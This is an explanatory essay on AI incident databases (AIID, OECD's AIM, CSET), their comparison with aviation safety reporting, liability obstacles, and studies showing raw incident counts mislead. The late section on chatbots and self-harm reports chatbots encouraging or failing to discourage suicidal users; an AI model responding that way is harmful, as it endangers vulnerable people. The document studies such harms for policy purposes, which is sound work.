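# AI incident databases and the claim that recording harms changes policy

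## What the incident trackers are and how they are meant to work

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. For example, a self-driving car might kill a pedestrian, or police might arrest an innocent person after a facial recognition system misidentifies them. Since 2018, a few organisations have collected accounts of such events in public databases. They took the idea largely from aviation, where authorities have long kept records of crashes and close calls.

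The case for using incident records in government rests largely on two trackers and a research centre. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue of incidents checked by human editors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member states, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which tracks news coverage automatically. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, studies the records and argues for laws requiring companies to report incidents.

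The people behind all three expect a shared record of failures to prevent repeats and to give governments evidence to act on. The claim that governments now want incident data is separate from the claim that the data has changed what they do, since the first could be true without the second.

### Where the records come from

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018. The Partnership on AI, an organisation funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and non-profits, backed the early work and launched the database publicly in November 2020. A new non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, has since taken it over.

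Anyone can submit a report, usually a link to a press article, and an editor decides whether the event qualifies. Reports about the same event share a number. Incident 3, for example, grouped 18 documents on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes when McGregor introduced the database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). The database held a little over 1,000 reports then. By May 2026 it held 6,173, according to McGregor's talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). Few people contribute much, though. The rankings on the AI Incident Database site credit one editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor, Khoa Lam, with 93.

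The AIID's working definition of an incident is deliberately broad. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that it includes alleged harms as well as proven ones, and near harms as well as actual ones. For example, the database has an entry for Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. At first, an ongoing risk did not qualify if it was not tied to a specific event. Editors held back at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians because they knew of no case of misidentification. In response, McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed two new categories in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022). An "issue" is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or come to light. A "variant" is a further event with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a known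 incident. Variants mean that editors don't have to create a new incident for every bad chatbot answer, so the number of AIID incidents does not match the number of times AI has harmed someone.

AIM has no editors at the door. The OECD released a first version in autumn 2023, in the same week as the OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (2023). A news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into "events" and tags them by topic. Some 1,000 AI-related events a day then go through a sorting process, which the OECD sets out in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*:

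1. A small language model (GPT-4o mini) discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
2. The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles, and the most common label wins. An event that began as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles point that way.
3. Another model (o3-mini) writes the title, summary, harm type and severity from the top three articles.
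4. The same model compares the new entry with the ten most similar old ones and merges duplicates.

Few entries remain each day, though the OECD gives two figures on the same page, about 10 and about 30. The OECD does not verify the articles. A channel for direct submissions is still in development.

*Defining AI incidents and related terms*, which the OECD published in May 2024, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms. Uber's cars running red lights, an incident in the AIID, would therefore be a hazard in AIM. Paeth and colleagues intend to align the AIID's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but the AIID would still count near misses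 as incidents while AIM would count them as hazards, so the two databases' counts can't be meaningfully added together or directly compared.

CSET mostly works with records that others have collected. Its staff contributed their own lists of cases to the AIID's first dataset, as the Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* acknowledged at the launch, and one of them, Zachary Arnold, helped develop the first criteria for an incident. CSET then turned to classification. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) introduced a standard framework for analysing harm, which separates tangible harms such as injury from intangible ones such as discrimination, and actual harms from potential ones. CSET analysts apply the resulting taxonomy to AIID entries. Two analysts classify each incident independently before peer review, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page. The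 work is slow, and by September 2024 CSET had labelled 214 of more than 750 incidents.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025) uses those labelled entries to trace how deployment led to harm in more than 200 cases, and identifies six recurring mechanisms. People cause harm intentionally by designing a system to do damage, misusing an ordinary system, or attacking one. The three unintentional mechanisms are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but still damages the setting where it is used. For instance, Starbucks used scheduling software that matched shifts to expected customer numbers, which left staff with erratic hours and incomes.

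The first 200 cases were not a random sample, so Hoffmann also applied the scheme to 200 randomly sampled cases. AI failures played a part in 89 of them. In 48, the available information was not enough to tell whether somebody had built a harmful system or misused a legitimate one. The distinction matters because a rule aimed at developers does little about users, and vice versa. Hoffmann proposes mandatory reporting that would collect details about the system involved.

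The three projects share sources and contributors. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's standard template for an incident report. The template keeps 29 of 88 possible criteria drawn from four existing sources, which include AIM and the AIID with CSET's taxonomy. McGregor and Heather Frase both contributed to it. Frase also sits on the board of the AIID's parent organisation and co-wrote CSET's main policy proposal, which McGregor reviewed. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means that when the AIID, the OECD and CSET all say incident reporting matters, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.

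### How the audience changed

McGregor's 2020 paper describes four kinds of user, none of whom are policymakers. In its examples, a product manager planning a video service for children finds incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content, and adds safeguards to the requirements. A risk officer at a social network searches for "translate" and learns that software once translated "good morning" as "attack them", which led to the user's arrest. An engineer reads that a camera system in China shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus, and adds similar images to the safety tests. The fourth group is researchers, who can count and cite the recorded cases.

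This scheme relies on companies to improve safety. McGregor also expected people to cite the entries in arguments at work, since colleagues who had seen a list of bad outcomes could no longer claim ignorance. The design also suited the sponsor, the Partnership on AI, whose members disagreed so sharply that they could not endorse even a Google competition to reduce bias in image recognition. The database therefore offered no official interpretation of its contents and let outsiders add their own, which is how it came to include CSET's taxonomy.

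Two years later the reasons had begun to shift toward policy. McGregor and colleagues justified their new categories partly by pointing to a changing policy environment, and they wanted definitions that future reporting laws could use. UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* then described the AIID as making harms discoverable to policymakers as well as developers and researchers. However, *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an outside account, still describes product managers, risk officers and engineers as the primary users.

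Unlike McGregor, the OECD presented its monitor as a policy tool from the start. At AIM's launch, it promised "real-time evidence to support policy and regulatory decisions about AI" and said the monitor would also inform a common framework for reporting. In a later overview, *AI Incidents*, it said officials might learn, for example, which systems are high-risk and which risks are new.

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) goes furthest, proposing that the US government set up three reporting channels at once because each has gaps that another can fill. Mandatory reporting by companies yields consistent data but misses whatever the law did not foresee. Voluntary reporting by those involved covers a wider range of incidents, but organisations have little reason to incriminate themselves. Citizen reporting, by the public, journalists and watchdogs,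 is good at catching unexpected incidents but seldom explains their causes. To find those causes, the paper also proposes an independent agency to investigate serious incidents, modelled on the US boards that investigate transport accidents.

Dixon and Frase's best evidence comes from hospitals. New York State's mandatory system logged 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary scheme received 176 from the state in roughly the same period. The voluntary scheme covered only severe events, so the gap probably exaggerates the effect of mandatory reporting. Their second comparison, from road safety, has a similar weakness because it compares investigations with reports. US regulators investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021, then recorded 522 crashes in under two years once manufacturers had to report them. Still,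 both cases make it plausible that a legal duty to report brings in many more records. For the separate claim that more records lead to better rules, Dixon and Frase offer one modest example. New York used its data to write protocols against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, and such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, though a drop of that size in a single year could easily be chance.

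### The argument as a chain

McGregor originally meant the database to improve safety by informing engineers. When something goes wrong, the press covers it and the database stores it. An engineer who finds even one relevant case can then build a better product.

The route through government has more steps. A harm occurs, somebody reports it, and somebody records it in a form that can be compared with other records. The records then show a pattern, officials learn of it, and they change a rule. A legislator who wants to regulate a whole industry generally needs to know that a case is typical or that a problem is growing, so the change of audience also raised the standard the data had to meet.

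| Step | AIID | AIM | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody reports the harm | Takes submissions from anyone, mostly press articles | Depends on the press | Proposes legal duties to report |
| Somebody records it in comparable form | Editors index each incident; outsiders classify some | Language models label each entry | Classifies a share of AIID entries; proposes a standard report |
| The records show a pattern | Leaves this mainly to researchers | Charts counts over time, by harm type, sector and country | Looks for mechanisms, as in Hoffmann's six |
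| The pattern reaches officials | Advises governments that ask | Has government delegates in the OECD's own committees | Writes for policymakers |
| Officials change a rule | Assumes it | Assumes it | Recommends it |

The OECD has the most direct links to officials. Staff of the European Commission and of US government bodies helped to chair the expert group that oversaw its reporting template. In the template, Perset and colleagues give no guidance on what anyone should do after an incident. Only seven of its 29 criteria are compulsory, and these do not include the name of the AI system or the company behind it, which matter for finding patterns.

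An AI incident registry has to choose between records that are easy to compare and count and records that can reveal something unexpected. *AI Incident Collection*, by Frase and Dixon, illustrates this choice with an example from banking. US banks must file a structured report on every transaction above $10,000, and criminals learned to move money without triggering one. A later form with room for free text is harder to analyse but much better at catching new kinds of crime. Frase and Dixon also concede that collecting incident data doesn't bring benefits automatically; somebody has to decide beforehand what action the data should support.

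The process is weakest near its start, when incidents have to be recorded and shared. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own databases and share them, but admits in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that after eight years this has not happened. Companies know most about their own failures, but a written record of harm could help someone sue them. Governments meet resistance when they collect data that could increase the liability of powerful firms. McGregor now advises companies to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because they have decades of experience with them and the politics are easier. The advice to companies partly returns to the 2020 argument, which also relied on firms to make AI safer.

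### Indicators and focusing events

The chain doesn't explain why officials would act on a pattern once they had seen it. Political scientists have studied that question. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of health and transport policy in Washington, John Kingdon examines how a condition that people put up with becomes a problem that government takes up. One route is through indicators, which are routinely collected figures such as highway deaths or disease rates. Officials use them to judge how big a problem is and whether it is getting worse. Another is a focusing event, a crisis or disaster that forces everyone to notice a subject.

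In *After Disaster* (1997), which covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Thomas Birkland defined the second idea, the focusing event, more strictly. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm, or suggests that greater harm could come, and the harm is concentrated in a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time, so officials have no chance to manage the news. Some disasters still change little, and much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use the opportunity.

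The builders of incident databases hold an indicator theory, whether or not they call it that. They expect officials to learn what needs fixing from an ongoing count of incidents, sorted by type. The main rival theory is that officials respond to a single shocking case and would do so without a database. Dixon and Frase themselves close with an example that fits the rival theory better. The German parliament voted to phase out nuclear power shortly after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, and the last plants closed in 2023. Dixon and Frase mean this as a warning about what badly handled harm does to public trust, but their example doesn't involve a running count of reactor faults.

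Some AI harms could hardly become focusing events. The Starbucks schedules hurt many workers a little at a time, with no single day on which the harm happened. A record that adds up such harms looks like one of the few ways to bring them to a legislature's attention, whereas a fatal crash or a notorious deepfake can get that attention without one.

The two theories can also both be right. Kingdon thought that an event rarely gets a subject far on the policy agenda by itself and usually has to reinforce a worry people already had. A database can supply evidence for that worry. Hoffmann found dozens of AIID incidents involving deepfake apps and non-consensual intimate images, and a legislator responding to one famous victim could cite them to show that the case is not isolated. In that situation, the famous case determines when legislators act, but the database still affects what the law covers.

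These possibilities should produce different evidence. If incident data works as an indicator, officials will act after a count has risen, and they will talk about the count. If focusing events prompt policy, officials' actions will cluster after particular cases, and they will talk about those cases. The mixed version is harder to detect, because lawmakers who decided on the day of the event can still cite a database afterwards.

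## The comparison with aviation safety reporting

McGregor modelled the AIID partly on aviation's accident records, and CSET's proposed investigation agency also borrows from aviation. The comparison usually merges two American systems. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and publishes its findings. NASA collects confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls from the people involved.

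### Investigators and confidential reporters

The NTSB is an independent federal agency. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy (2026), told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that it must establish the cause or probable cause of every civil aviation accident and serious incident in the country. Its investigators work from flight recorders, radar data, wreckage and interviews. They recommend changes but cannot impose them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, has that power. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, argue that companies cooperate more readily with the NTSB because it has no regulatory power and lets outside parties take part in its investigations.

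NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects reports of events that fell short of an accident. Anyone in aviation can file a report, but nearly all come from pilots. Pilots filed 2,452 of the 2,568 reports received in March 1996, according to *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), an article in the system's newsletter, CALLBACK.

William Reynard, who directed the system from 1980 to 1996, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* what people who file reports get in return. The FAA promises not to use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish them. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if they broke the rule unintentionally, have had no other violation in the past five years, and filed within ten days. Neither promise covers crimes or accidents. NASA forwards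 those reports, including names, to the Justice Department or the NTSB.

In Reynard's time, a lawyer read each report before specialists working for a NASA contractor took over. They could telephone the reporter for more detail. Afterwards they cut off the strip with the reporter's name, posted it back, and deleted the names of people, companies and aircraft. If a hazard looked urgent, they sent an alert to whoever could investigate or fix it. NASA staff and the FAA's safety office also discussed the latest problems by telephone every two weeks. The specialists were allowed to check a report only with its author, and NASA could not order anyone to act on one.

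*NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) records that 1,464 reports led to 130 alerts in the system's first three months. The FAA and others replied to 108 of the alerts and were taking action on 70. The figures don't measure how many of those hazards went away, but they are direct evidence that incident reports can get a regulator to act without a crash.

The FAA had tried to run such a programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to take over and kept paying for it. By 1996 NASA had handled more than 338,000 reports without revealing who had filed them, according to CALLBACK. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, has noted that about 42 percent of reports involve no violation, so immunity isn't the only reason people file them.

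### How much credit the records deserve

In a 2020 paper, McGregor says that commercial aviation owes much of its growing safety to a shared database of past accidents and incidents. As evidence, McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, after decades of improvements to "safety systems and training". The argument concerns the kind of database that holds finished investigations, not NASA's confidential reports.

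Much else changed over those fifty years. Reynard credits much better aircraft, cockpit electronics, air traffic control equipment and ground facilities, and thinks human error came to stand out partly because the machinery had become so much safer. AOPA points to ground proximity warning systems, which alert a crew that is flying too close to terrain. Investigations prompted some of these improvements, so subtracting them from the total wouldn't isolate the contribution of record-keeping. Shared records could account for a lot of the 81-fold figure or fairly little of it.

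The NASA system's effect is even harder to quantify. The system started six years into the period, and its successes are crashes that didn't happen. Reynard conceded that "It is impossible to document a non-event," but still thought it reasonable to believe that the system had saved lives.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. A controller had cleared it for the approach while it was still 44 nautical miles out, without giving a minimum altitude. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet at once. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place but landed safely. They reported it through United's new internal programme, and United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. NASA's *ASRS*, a history and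 defence of the reporting system, calls this failure to share the warning a "precipitating factor" in the system's creation.

The NTSB's accident report, which the FAA (2022) has republished, supports that story but shows that the FAA already knew about the problem, which the story leaves out. United's staff had contacted the Dulles control tower after the near miss and came away believing that controllers would handle the approach differently. The Air Force had questioned the FAA's procedures in 1967. In July 1970, TWA warned the FAA that the unclear clearances were potentially disastrous. That December the FAA issued a notice telling controllers to take care, but it cancelled the notice six months later. The NTSB found that the FAA's failure to resolve the confusion, which it had known about for several years, contributed to the crash.

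A national reporting system might well have carried United's warning to TWA's pilots, but it is less clear that it would have changed the FAA's procedures. TWA had warned the FAA in writing before the crash. The agency promised a study and issued its temporary notice, but the confusion remained.

The reporting system is the standard example of learning from near misses, but it does seem to have needed a disaster to get started. The FAA announced its first version five months after the crash. The idea was much older. Reynard traces incident reporting in aviation to the early 1940s, and CALLBACK describes "many years of effort" to win support for a national scheme. This fits Kingdon's view that a disaster usually has to reinforce an existing worry to have an effect.

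### The warnings at Reagan National

Half a century later, aviation had far more data. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Jana Price (2026), who led the NTSB's work on safety data after the crash, lists six systems that took reports from people and four that tracked aircraft. Several of these systems had recorded planes and helicopters coming close to each other near the airport.

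| Source | What it counted | How many |
|---|---|---|
| FAA flight-track data (PDARS) | Planes and helicopters within 1,000 feet | 4,067 from January 2018 to February 2025, or 65.6 a month |
| FAA flight-track data (PDARS) | Planes and helicopters within 500 feet | 348 in the same period, or 5.6 a month |
| Risk-detection system (ARIA) | Planes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
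| Collision-avoidance equipment on aircraft | Instructions to pilots to climb or descend | 15 a month |
| Reports from people | Close calls between planes and helicopters | Slightly more than 18 a year |

The counts overlap and use different thresholds, so they can't be added together. The monthly averages in the first two rows fit about 62 months of data better than the 86 months in the stated range. The best-known figure is from March 2025, when Homendy announced that there had been 15,214 "close-proximity events" between October 2021 and December 2024, as FlightGlobal reported. That is 390 a month, which matches the ARIA row. The events were probably detected by software comparing aircraft positions, although Homendy described the source as a voluntary reporting system.

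Pilots and controllers reported far fewer encounters. About 67 a year were within 500 feet, so even if every report concerned one of these, they would have reported only slightly more than a quarter of them. The Army's own system contained no near misses.

The data made little difference before the crash. Price found that nobody used some of the tracking systems to look for close encounters, and that the people involved had no standard definition of one. Helicopter crews didn't know that they had set off collision warnings in other aircraft. A working group proposed changes to the helicopter route, but the FAA did not adopt them. FAA rules required an annual review of the route, but the agency could not produce a record of any. A review could have shown that a helicopter at the recommended maximum height might pass only about 75 feet below a plane landing on runway 33. Price also found that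 air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* quotes the NTSB's statement of the probable cause, which includes the FAA's failure to review the available data and to act on recommendations.

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the crash. On 14 March, three days after the NTSB issued urgent recommendations, the FAA removed the dangerous stretch of route from its charts. It also closed two runways during certain helicopter flights, which was more than the NTSB had asked for. The wider review was slower. The FAA analysed helicopter routes at other airports but left out Reagan National, and it had not given the NTSB its separate analysis of that airport by the time of the final report. Congress was still taking evidence in February 2026, when Homendy presented the findings to a committee.

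This is strong evidence against the idea that a rising or alarming count is enough to make officials act. The crash determined when they acted, and the counts then helped the NTSB argue that the danger was permanent. But this is only one case, and it was chosen because prevention failed. If somebody had looked at the data and closed the route in 2019, there would have been no crash, and few people would know about the closure.

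### Regulation after disasters

Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, argues that new technologies have usually been regulated after an incident. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain moved responsibility for offshore safety out of the department that also promoted production. A release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to European rules on plants that handle dangerous chemicals. Lupo thinks incidents are so useful to regulators because the weaknesses of complex machines often stay hidden until something goes wrong.

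Piper Alpha and Seveso were focusing events that drew attention without a database. Two of Lupo's other examples better support the case for databases. American road deaths had reached 50,000 a year by 1966, when the emphasis began to shift from preventing collisions to building cars that protect people in them. In aviation, an analysis of seven accidents that killed 1,460 people between 1976 and 2001 led to international English-language tests for pilots and controllers. No single crash would have established that pattern. The change was also slow, as countries had until 2011 to comply.

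Lupo draws these cases from existing literature on regulation and doesn't count the incidents after which nothing changed. The cases make it likely that harm tends to come before regulation, but they can't show how often harm leads to it. AI regulation may not follow this order. Lupo describes a rush to regulate AI while evidence from incidents was still limited, and found that none of 108 sets of AI ethics guidelines provided for a proper system of incident analysis.

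### What AI lacks

An aviation warning has an obvious audience. For example, every pilot who flies into Dulles needs to know about a confusing approach there. AI incidents come from hospitals, police forces, banks and homes, and a chatbot company can learn very little from a wrongful arrest after a face-matching error. McGregor recognised this in 2020 and designed the AIID to accept categories that nobody had foreseen.

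The AIID also has less evidence to work with than the NTSB. NTSB investigators can use a cockpit recording to establish that a 0.8-second microphone click blocked the words "pass behind that" seconds before a collision. The AIID relies mainly on press coverage by reporters who rarely have access to the system that failed. Wei and Heim conclude that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that most of the AIID's leading contributors come from civil society rather than industry or government.

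A more basic difference from the AIID is that the NASA system accepts near misses and sends accidents elsewhere. This makes reporting safer, because an event that hurt nobody seldom leads to a lawsuit. Most AIID entries describe an actual or alleged harm, so many of them would not qualify for the NASA system, whose usual reports are closer to what the OECD calls hazards. The NASA system also protects individual pilots from their regulator. AI companies fear being sued by the people they have harmed, and copying the pilots' immunity would not protect them from those lawsuits.

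Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, medicine, dams and pesticides. They found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability. Systems designed for learning work best when reporters have nothing to fear, so agencies without regulatory power tend to run them. Regulators usually handle accountability, which requires names and penalties, through compulsory reports. AI incident databases are meant to do some of both, since they publicly name companies while their advocates hope the same companies will volunteer more information.

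Even a close copy of the NASA system can fail. US railways have one, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join. They compete fiercely and already withhold details of their models. They also have almost no unions, and unions help to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

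### Lawsuits and the case for starting with security

The AIID's parent organisation is called a collaborative because McGregor expected companies and governments to share their own records. In June 2026 McGregor attributed companies' reluctance to do so mainly to the risk of being sued. A person seeking damages under tort law has to establish a harm, and an incident report describes one. Lawyers can demand a company's documents during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, so a frank account of what went wrong could help the plaintiff's case.

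Recent cases have made this a practical worry. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting the result. Character.AI, a chatbot company, settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits. McGregor says many companies still collect complaints, bug reports and model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without the label of harms.

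Evidence from other industries supports this explanation. Wei and Heim found that people and companies often cite fear of liability as a reason for not reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. The railway example suggests that legal protection alone would not be enough.

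McGregor advises companies to handle incidents internally, through their own lawyers and engineers. This could make individual products safer, but it would leave AI roughly where aviation was in October 1974, when United had learned from its near miss and TWA had not. NASA's history of the reporting system makes the same objection to reporting schemes that stay inside one company.

The obstacle to governments collecting AI incident data is political. The US already collects data on plane crashes, drug reactions and dangerous consumer products, but the product regulator had to fight for the authority to do so, and companies still contest it. Software has no comparable tradition of data collection. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report only certain serious incidents, and McGregor says no government yet has the means to collect and distribute incident data at scale.

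McGregor suggests starting with security incidents because companies and governments generally see the benefit of sharing information about software vulnerabilities. McGregor also wants governments to label these records clearly as security data, to avoid conflict with people who work on other kinds of harm. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress that June, would start with definitions and voluntary reporting, which McGregor hopes could later extend to other kinds of harm.

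Starting with security is probably easier, but it has drawbacks. A wrongful arrest or a badly designed work schedule is not a security incident, so much of what the AIID records would have to wait. Publishing a vulnerability can also help attackers. Security reporting is also fragmented despite its long history. Wei and Heim count at least 45 separate requirements across 22 US federal agencies. They also note that reporting systems have historically begun with safety and then moved on to security, the reverse of McGregor's order.

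Security offers some of the best evidence that reporting can change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1 percent. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent. Wei and Heim suggest the reporting laws may have worked by deterring careless practices. If so, the laws worked because companies had something to fear from a report, which is the opposite of the blameless culture McGregor admires in aviation.

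## What studies of the incident records have found

Researchers who have examined AI incident records find them a poor guide to whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Recorded incidents have multiplied, but their count is a useful indicator only if it tracks the harm that AI systems do.

### More incidents or more news

By 5 December 2026 the OECD had collected about 19,660 incidents and hazards in its incident monitor, AIM. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the monitor's news reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and some come and go. A theme's share can shrink even while its number of incidents grows.

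In January 2026 TIME reported that AIID incidents in which people used AI maliciously, particularly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. Incidents involving deepfake video now outnumber those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

Over the same years, the press covered AI much more. In January, the OECD (2026) told an AI conference that incidents were rising in number but holding steady as a share of all AI-related news events. By late November, the OECD was reporting on the front page of *AIM* that the share had fallen. Dividing by AI news is a sensible way to correct for press attention, but it doesn't measure how much people use AI. More stories about product launches or share prices would lower the share even if the products were as dangerous as before.

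Some AIM entries don't describe an incident. Six of the 18 entries dated 26 or 27 November 2026 are warnings or forecasts. In one, the Pope warns about military AI, and in another, JP Morgan predicts job losses. AIM classes these as hazards, although a speech about a danger hardly fits the OECD's definition of a hazard. The number of entries therefore rises with the amount of commentary about AI.

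Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain what a raw count leaves out. McGregor is one of the co-authors, so this criticism comes partly from the AIID's own founder. They argue that a count mixes at least three things, which roughly multiply together:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms that somebody reports

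If the number of recorded incidents triples, people may be using AI three times as much, the systems may have become three times as dangerous, or journalists may be noticing three times as many cases. A government might restrict access to a product that is spreading quickly, but it would look for a design fault in one that had become more dangerous. If only the reporting had changed, there might be nothing new to fix.

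Self-driving cars show why incident counts should be compared with how much a technology is used. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The mileage figures are rough because they come from industry announcements, but they would have to be very wrong for the crash rate to have risen.

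### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example is a harm that no law requires companies to count. Mengesha and colleagues looked at conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and wanted to know how often the chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

The researchers first checked the incident databases. AIM had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but many were duplicates or general articles about chatbots and suicide. AIM processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it can list a death and a lawsuit that follows months later as separate incidents. Removing the duplicates and general articles left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

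The AIID had 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the number of harmful conversations behind each entry varies enormously. Software estimated the total at 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters.

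For their own estimate, the researchers turned to usage data:

1. They estimated how many people in the US used any chatbot each week, based on ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who live in the US. The figure rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had said that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that figure to every chatbot gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
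3. OpenAI had also published test results for successive models. From these, the researchers assumed that 60 percent of responses were harmful until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM entries before cleaning | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
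| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.67 |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm rose by two-thirds while the number of conversations tripled, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. (The paper prints the fraction upside down; it should be 1.67 divided by 3.) Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful. If both had risen, the pattern would be "escalating".

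To allow for error, the researchers assumed each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values from those ranges and classified each result, which gave weights of 58.6 percent to mitigating, 9.8 percent to escalating and 31.6 percent to unclassifiable. These weights aren't measured probabilities, because they depend on error margins the researchers chose by judgement.

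The estimate also relies heavily on OpenAI. The 0.15 percent figure comes from October 2025, and the researchers applied it to both years, so the threefold rise in exposure reflects only the growth in users. The harmful share stays at 60 percent until August 2025, so the whole improvement comes from OpenAI's account of its own newer models. OpenAI measured those models on "challenging" conversations, where bad answers are probably more common than usual, so the totals may well be too high. ChatGPT may also be a poor stand-in for Character.AI and similar services, which tend to agree with their users and are popular with teenagers, the group involved in many of the best-known suicide cases.

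Even so, the example is a serious problem for using incident counts as an indicator. A legislator who saw AIM's matches rise from 8 to 77 could easily conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous, when the average conversation had probably become safer. But one who saw only the falling rate could miss an extra 1.6 million harmful conversations. The databases barely affected the final estimate, because four or five confirmed cases can't narrow a figure in the millions by much. For harms this private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies instead.

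Their method works worst for deliberate misuse, the category that TIME found had grown fastest. They tried it on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms and on deepfake scams, but could not classify either because attackers don't disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported.

### What the press misses

Before a harm reaches a database, somebody has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell someone. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it. A case can be lost at any of these stages. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot answer that goes viral in the US to reach a database easily. In their contrasting example, a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually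 replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

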